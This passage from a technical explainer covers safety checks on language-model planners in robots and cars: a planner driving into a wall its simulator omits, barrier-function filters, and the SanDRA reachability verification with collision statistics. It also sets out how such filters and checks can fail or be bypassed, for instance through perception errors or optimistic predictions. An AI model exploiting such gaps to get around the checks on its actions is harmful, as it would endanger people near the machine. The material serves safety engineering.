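| 4.39% | 17% | 3% |
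| 1.14% | 63% | 40% |
| 0.24% | 91% | 83% |

With the farthest wall, it would take about 1,250 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one contact.

Aguilar Martín then gave a planner a simulator without the wall. At every wall position, the planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because the large reward was behind it. The cart had almost never hit the wall in the tests. It stayed at the wall because, each time the planner made a new plan, the simulator showed it passing through. With the wall at the position in the middle row, the average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner whose simulator included the wall.

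Better language models solve only part of this problem. When the examples included contacts with a wall or a similar hard stop, models in the GPT-5 family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Every program written from examples without contact left the rule out and passed the test. None of 156 attempts recovered the rule for a two-dimensional region where a moving object gets stuck, even with examples of it.

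The same arithmetic applies to a cost function. If its fault shows in one scene out of 400, then 40 randomly chosen test scenes miss it 90% of the time. Tests that run the actual planner are much more informative than random ones, since a single episode would have revealed the missing wall. But that episode has to run on the real system or in a simulator that contains the wall. If the test simulator also omits the wall, as the planner's does, the cart will appear to reach its reward.

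### A safety filter after the planner

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out. A common kind uses a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the planner's action and the robot moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter chooses the closest action $u$ that keeps $h$ from falling too fast:

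$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side of the condition is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action $u$. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so $h$ may fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at all on it.

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall and can set its speed directly. Let $h$ be the distance to the wall and $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The condition then limits the speed to twice the distance. If the planner commands 1.5 metres per second, the filter changes nothing at 1 metre from the wall, but reduces the speed to 1 metre per second at 0.5 metres and to 0.2 metres per second at 0.1 metres.

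The filter never uses the cost function, so it protects equally well against a wrong weight, a missing term or a false premise. Du and Chan consider such a filter essential for a language model in a control loop. However, its guarantee depends on much the same conditions as hard constraints do. If the camera places the wall 20 centimetres too far away, the robot hits it at 0.4 metres per second. A heavy robot can't change its speed at once, so $h$ also has to account for the braking distance. There must also be an action that satisfies the condition.

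The filter also protects only against what $h$ describes. A filter that kept a care robot away from the patient's arm would stop the robot from scratching an itch there. To prevent a force of 3,000 newtons, the filter would need a limit on force and a reliable way to predict or measure that force.

If the planner does not account for the filter, it may keep commanding the same blocked movement, and the robot will stay at the boundary instead of trying another route. Similarly, Kostelac and colleagues note that using MPC itself to correct a learned policy's unsafe actions can make the robot too cautious.

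### Checking every state the car can reach

A filter checks one action at a time, whereas reachability analysis computes all the states a vehicle could reach over the next few seconds without hitting anything. If this set becomes empty, the vehicle cannot carry out the intended manoeuvre safely.

In SanDRA, GPT-4o ranks three pairs of actions, such as accelerating and moving to the right lane, instead of writing a cost function. Software translates each pair into a logical formula, can add formal versions of traffic rules, and computes the reachable set. The car uses the first pair whose set does not become empty. If all three fail, it follows a fail-safe plan.

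In one simulated scene, the user told the car to drive faster as it approached an intersection at 7.7 metres per second. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. The reachable set for that choice became empty after 2.4 seconds because of the vehicle ahead. GPT-4o's next choice, moving right at a steady speed, also failed. The option of slowing down in the current lane passed.

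With three traffic rules added, even slowing down failed. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking hard, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The fail-safe plan stopped the car.

A rejection in this method is more certain than an acceptance. Exact reachable sets are too hard to compute, so the software uses a slightly larger set that contains the exact one. If the larger set is empty, the exact one must be too, but the exact one can also be empty when the larger one is not. Much of the guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe plan, which the system computes in parallel.

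Lin and colleagues tested the system in a highway simulator, running each of ten starting situations three times. They compared it with DiLu, in which a language model chooses actions without a formal check. The table shows results for dense traffic on four lanes.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance in successful runs | Time spent on fail-safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 94.8 m | |
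| SanDRA, likeliest movement of other cars | 73% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| The same with traffic rules | 97% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements of other cars | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| The same with traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The results depended heavily on how the check predicted the movements of other cars. Without the traffic rules, 27% of runs ended in a collision when the check assumed the most likely movement, compared with 47% for DiLu. In lighter traffic, this version had collisions in 17% of runs, compared with 7% for DiLu. The check that allowed for every movement had no collisions in any setting. Its safety guarantee assumes that other drivers stay within the modelled limits, and each run lasted only about six seconds.

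Adding the traffic rules made the car brake about a quarter of the time and cover less distance. Much of this happened because many runs began with the car already too close to the one ahead.

The same check could protect a planner whose cost function comes from a language model. Lin and colleagues point out that a trajectory planner can use the reachable sets as constraints, so it would look for the lowest-cost plan that stays inside them. The language model could then write any cost function but could not change the sets. Verification took 33 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o's answer. Verification is therefore fast enough for a planner that runs ten times a second, but too slow for one that runs 40 times a second, like the one on Williams and colleagues' car.
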